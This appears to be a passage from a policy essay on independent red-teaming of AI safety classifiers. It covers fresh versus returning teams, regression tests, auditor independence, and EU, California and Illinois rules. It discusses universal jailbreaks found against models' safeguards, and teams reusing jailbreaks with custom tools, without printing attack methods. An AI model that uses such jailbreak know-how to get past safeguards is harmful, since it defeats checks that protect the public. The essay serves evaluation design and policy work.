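
### What governments add to the evidence

Officials with security clearances can use knowledge that other testers lack. They may know where real groups have struggled when trying to make a weapon, and they can write questions about those steps without showing the questions to outsiders. But an institute gets this benefit only if it uses its own questions. AISI used OpenAI's questions when it attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

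Governments also don't sell the models they test, so they have less reason than a developer to decide that a doubtful jailbreak failed. But they have other interests. Executive Order 14409 aims to strengthen American dominance in AI, and CAISI's agreements are partly meant to inform the government about international competition. An institute that relies on voluntary access may also hesitate to embarrass a company whose next model it wants to test. These pressures seem weaker than a company's interest in its own launch, but they could still bias a government's results.

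The institutes' greatest advantage is probably their access to the same model with and without its safeguards. A red team with an ordinary account can get an answer past the filters but can't tell whether the model could have given a fuller one. A team that also has the unguarded model can compare the two answers to see how much of the model's capability the jailbreak unlocked.

### What limits them

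Voluntary access affects which systems get tested. The Congressional Research Service warns that the new American framework could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. If developers hold back the models they are least sure of, the results will look better than they would if all models were tested.

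Thirty days is short for this work. AISI spent two weeks improving prompts and tools for a single model, which would use nearly half of that time before the testers had measured anything else. Breaking safeguards may soon take longer too. If a future system needed 40 times as much effort as the one that took seven hours to break, an expert would need about 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. Four experts could work that many hours in under two weeks, but they would get less done if they all pursued the same ideas.

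Developers can also change the system after it has been tested. Suppose an institute has thirty days for testing and finds a universal jailbreak on day 20, and the developer retrains its classifiers by day 27. The testers then have three days to attack the new version. If they find nothing, the developer could truthfully report that it fixed the institute's findings, but the released version would have had only three days of testing. An institute can guard against this by requiring the developer to stop changing the system before the last round of testing, or by repeating the test after release. CAISI's agreements allow tests after release, which should provide better evidence about the product people use.

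Governments can also stop or redirect testing for reasons unrelated to its quality. Within four months of the executive order, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports and asked companies not to share models with AISI. Officials outside the institutes made both decisions. The administration may have had good security reasons, but buyers and foreign regulators who relied on CAISI's reports had no way to replace them.

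Unpublished results mainly help the officials who read them and the developers who fix what the testers found. If a company announces that a government institute tested its model, readers need to know whether the institute attacked the safeguards or measured the model's abilities, which version it tested, how many hours it spent and whether it got past the safeguards. An institute could publish all of this without describing any attack. AISI came close when it reported the expert time, the type of misuse and the standard for success behind its 40-fold comparison, but it did not name the two systems, so readers could not use the result to choose between them.

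## Keeping assessors independent over repeated rounds of testing

When a red team finds a jailbreak, it can tell the developer how the attack works or keep the method for testing later versions. Telling the developer is usually right, because people are using the product and only the developer can fix it. But the developer also learns how the team works. If the same team later finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from people whose attacks the developer has never seen.

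Improving a safeguard and certifying it therefore compete for the same experts. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions of our system". The two institutes also assess Anthropic's models to advise their governments, and FAR.AI ranks the models on its public leaderboard. Cunningham and colleagues don't say which versions each group attacked, or whether Anthropic used the findings in the next version. If it did, FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 partly shows how the model holds up against attackers whose habits Anthropic already knew. OpenAI is in a similar position because it has fixed faults that CAISI and UK AISI found.

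### Old attacks and new attackers

After repairing a safeguard, a developer usually checks whether the old attack still works, which software engineers call a regression test. This takes little effort, because anyone with the recorded prompts can run it, and if the attack still works, the repair has clearly failed. In a new assessment, other people try to find another way past the safeguard, which takes skilled attackers and often weeks of work.

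Even a regression test needs many tries, because an attack that still works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. By the rule of three, testers need about 60 failed tries to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%. They should also try close variants of the attack. The team that found the attack is best placed to do this because it knows which parts mattered.

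Variants of a jailbreak can differ in how much help they get from a model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions under two jailbreaks similar to those that had beaten their older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A variant that preserved more of the model's ability would be more dangerous than either, and testers who only replayed these two attacks would not find it.

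Regression tests are most useful when a developer changes a safeguard for reasons other than blocking attacks. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers twice mainly to cut costs, and a cheaper design can let through an attack that the previous one stopped. It makes sense to keep every old attack and rerun them all after each change. The developer already knows these attacks, so a perfect score shows only that old problems have stayed fixed.

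### Three teams and two repairs

Suppose a developer hires three equally skilled red teams, none of which has worked on its safeguard. Each gets 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives as appropriate for most model evaluations. The rounds might go like this:

| Round | Version | Result | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Team A finds a universal jailbreak | Nothing yet, except that it has found a fault to repair |
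| 2 | After the first repair | A's attack fails, but Team B finds another | The repair blocks A's attack |
| 3 | After the second repair | A's and B's attacks fail, and Team C finds nothing | One fresh team could not break this version in 20 days |

The last claim is useful, but it covers only the version Team C attacked. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had tested "an early version of the safeguards" for its o3 model. The result of such a test applies to the released product only if the developer changed nothing important afterwards.

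Now suppose Team C finds a jailbreak two days before the planned release. The developer repairs it overnight, and all three teams confirm that their attacks no longer work. But each team has helped shape the safeguard, and no fresh team has attacked the version about to ship. An accurate announcement would be that all three teams broke the safeguard and that the developer has blocked the attacks they reported.

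The developer could postpone the release and hire a fourth team. Four rounds of 20 business days take 16 weeks, not counting repairs, so the developer will be under strong pressure not to wait. It could instead release the system to a small group of vetted customers while the fourth team works, which seems a reasonable compromise if the jailbreak made the system help with weapons. If the remaining risk is small, it could release the system to everyone and publish the fourth team's result later. Under the EU Code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards or restrict access as appropriate, then conduct "another round" of risk analysis before it proceeds. The Code doesn't require new people for that round.

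A developer may also be tempted to stop at the first clean round. Suppose every version still has a universal jailbreak and each fresh team has a 60% chance of finding it. A single team would miss it 40% of the time. A developer who allows up to three rounds and stops as soon as a team finds nothing will get a clean round with probability

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

With up to five rounds, the figure is 92%. The developer can then truthfully announce that a fresh team found no jailbreak, even though at least one remains after the repairs.

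Real repairs sometimes do better than that. Suppose one repair in five removes the last universal jailbreak. After a repair and a clean round, the chance that one remains is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 62%

If a second fresh team also finds nothing in the same version, the chance falls to 39%, provided the teams miss jailbreaks independently of each other. It falls less if the teams have similar ideas. A developer could therefore commit in advance to releasing only a version in which two fresh teams have found nothing. The number of earlier failures matters too. If a developer needed six repairs to get one clean round, readers have reason to doubt that one repair in five removes the last jailbreak.

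### Payment, rotation and barriers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rules for AI assessors that draw heavily on financial auditing. Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain if audits became common, but other industries already use most of these rules.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an assessor's pay should not depend on the result. This isn't enough, because an assessor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An assessor that earns equal fees from every client needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. Few companies build the most capable models, so Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a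 higher limit, though an assessor could also take on clients outside that group.

The red-teamers' bonus in Clymer and colleagues' example is compatible with the rule about pay if someone outside the red team grades the answers for a fixed fee.

Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to keep their audits strictly separate from consulting. For safeguards, one team would help with repairs and another, under a separate contract and budget, would certify the result. If the product team controls both budgets, it can cut the certifying team's hours when a launch is running late. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund that leading AI companies would pay into, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. A company could not then stop paying an assessor it disliked. But the companies might all prefer lenient assessors, so people from outside the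 industry would need to control the fund.

A cooling-off period, a break between working for a company and auditing it, weakens personal and financial ties. But it doesn't remove a red team's old attacks from the developer's training data, so a team that comes back after two years with the same methods is not fresh. Rotating in new teams avoids this but takes a lot of people. A developer that releases four models a year and wants three fresh teams for each would need 12 teams a year. If long cooling-off periods would leave too few experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical tasks in an audit, but not lead it.

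During an assessment, the staff who tune the safeguard should not see the team's prompts or partial results. Even if the tested version is frozen, they could use this information to start fitting the next version to the team's style. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors consider adding "canary" data to their tests, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model was trained on those tests. The rule against sharing results needs an exception for urgent findings about a product already in use. The team could report these to a security officer outside the tuning group, and the final report could record that the round ended early.

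### Criteria, counts and the right to publish

As with a sequestered test set, the parties should fix the grader and the criterion for success before the first round. They should also write down how long each team will have and what will happen if the last team succeeds, a practice scientists call preregistration. Each team still needs freedom to choose its methods. Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to be able to change the scope when they notice something unexpected. Assessors could report such additions separately to keep the planned test's result intact.

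The developer should then publish the results of every round, including the failures. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their four bounties, but not for the attacks by outside experts.

Assessors also need a right to publish that the developer can't veto. Suppose five teams test a safeguard and the developer blocks the reports of the three that broke it. Even if the other two reports are accurate, anyone who reads only those will think the safeguard is much stronger than it is. A developer can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and to delay publication of details that would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues would let companies respond to draft findings at set points, and would include those responses in the final record where appropriate, so that readers could see what the company disputed and how the auditors dealt with it.

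Outside researchers without a contract risk losing their accounts, because companies ban users who try to misuse their models, and testing a safeguard can look just like misuse. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. The protection would apply only to people who disclose weaknesses responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Companies could make such promises without waiting for legislation. Contracted auditors may also need some legal protection, since a small firm could otherwise refuse to assess the riskiest systems for fear that a developer would sue over a bad report.

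### What the rules require

The EU Code has the most detailed provisions on outside evaluators. Companies can follow it to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, or they can show it in other ways. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules.

For models covered by its safety chapter, the Code requires companies to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own staff. Independent evaluators have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. This probably excludes a contractor whose income comes from tuning the company's safeguards, but it does not exclude a government institute or an unpaid researcher whose findings shaped them. The Code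 also entitles evaluators to past test results and relevant training data where appropriate. This access helps them find weaknesses, but it can lead them towards attacks the developer already knows.

A company may go without outside evaluators under two exceptions. The first applies if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. A company that repaired a safeguard after release might use the second exception, because the model's capabilities would be unchanged and the company would expect the repair to reduce the risk. It could then skip the outside test when a fresh team would be most useful.

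After release, the Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Companies may not train on these tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These promises seem to cover only evaluators the company has selected, and the section on testing before release has no matching promise about retaliation or publication. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, has asked for future versions of the Code to include robust safe harbours for evaluators, for tests both before and after release.

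California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires much less. Large developers must publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), disclose the "involvement of third-party evaluators (if any)". A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for lacking a strong requirement for outside verification. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable and describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but it also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

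In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), requires each of these developers to hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year from January 1, 2028. An auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

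*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the Illinois audits check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. If the framework promises red-teaming, an auditor presumably wouldn't have to attack anything to confirm that it took place. The audit would still be useful, because the auditor can see unredacted documents and might notice that a company had left failed rounds of red-teaming out of its public account.

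Voluntary standards leave a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the result. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of national AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends that evaluators who refine a test over several runs record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That would be a good rule for repeated red-teaming, but the guide excludes safeguard testing.

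OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers safeguards and recommends that reports describe the claim being tested, the exact system, the effort spent and the checks on validity. Its list omits the number of previous testing rounds and whether the assessor helped with earlier repairs.

None of these provisions explicitly requires assessors who took no part in tuning the safeguard. They mostly define independence by money and control, as financial auditors do. But a safeguard can adapt to a red team's methods in a way that a company's accounts don't adapt to an auditor's, so an assessor with no financial ties can still provide a poor test of it.

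### The cost of separation

Strict separation could waste scarce expertise. Few people can break the best safeguards, and those who have spent months on one know where it is weak. OpenAI's playbook describes how UK AISI's experts built custom software to reuse their jailbreak of GPT-5.5 throughout long tasks. A new team would have to build its own tools, and might spend much of its time learning what the previous team knew.

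The Frontier Model Forum gives several purposes for outside assessments, including confirming a developer's claims and adding expertise the developer lacks. Experts brought in to add knowledge work best when they can talk freely with the engineers. In an older report, the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, found that companies' own evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but warned that organisations might judge themselves too leniently.

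These are good reasons to let experienced teams help with repairs, but they don't justify relying on the same teams to certify the result. A developer could use returning teams in the early rounds, when it wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, and save one or two fresh teams for the final version. This would need fewer new people than the three-team schedule. The returning teams' results would still be worth publishing. If testers who know a safeguard well can't find anything new, the repairs may have stopped more than the old attacks, although the testers may also have run out of ideas.

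Separation doesn't have to slow repairs, because a developer can fix a live product the same day and wait for a fresh team only before claiming that the new version is secure. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that name the version and settings they cover and lose their status, pending a review, after a material change. There is not yet an agreed definition of a material change. If every classifier update cancelled the certificate, a safeguard that changed weekly would hardly ever have one. Regression tests could be enough for small updates, with a fresh team required after any redesign and at least every few months. Many small updates can add up to a different safeguard, so the certificate should record how many the developer has made since a fresh team last tested it.
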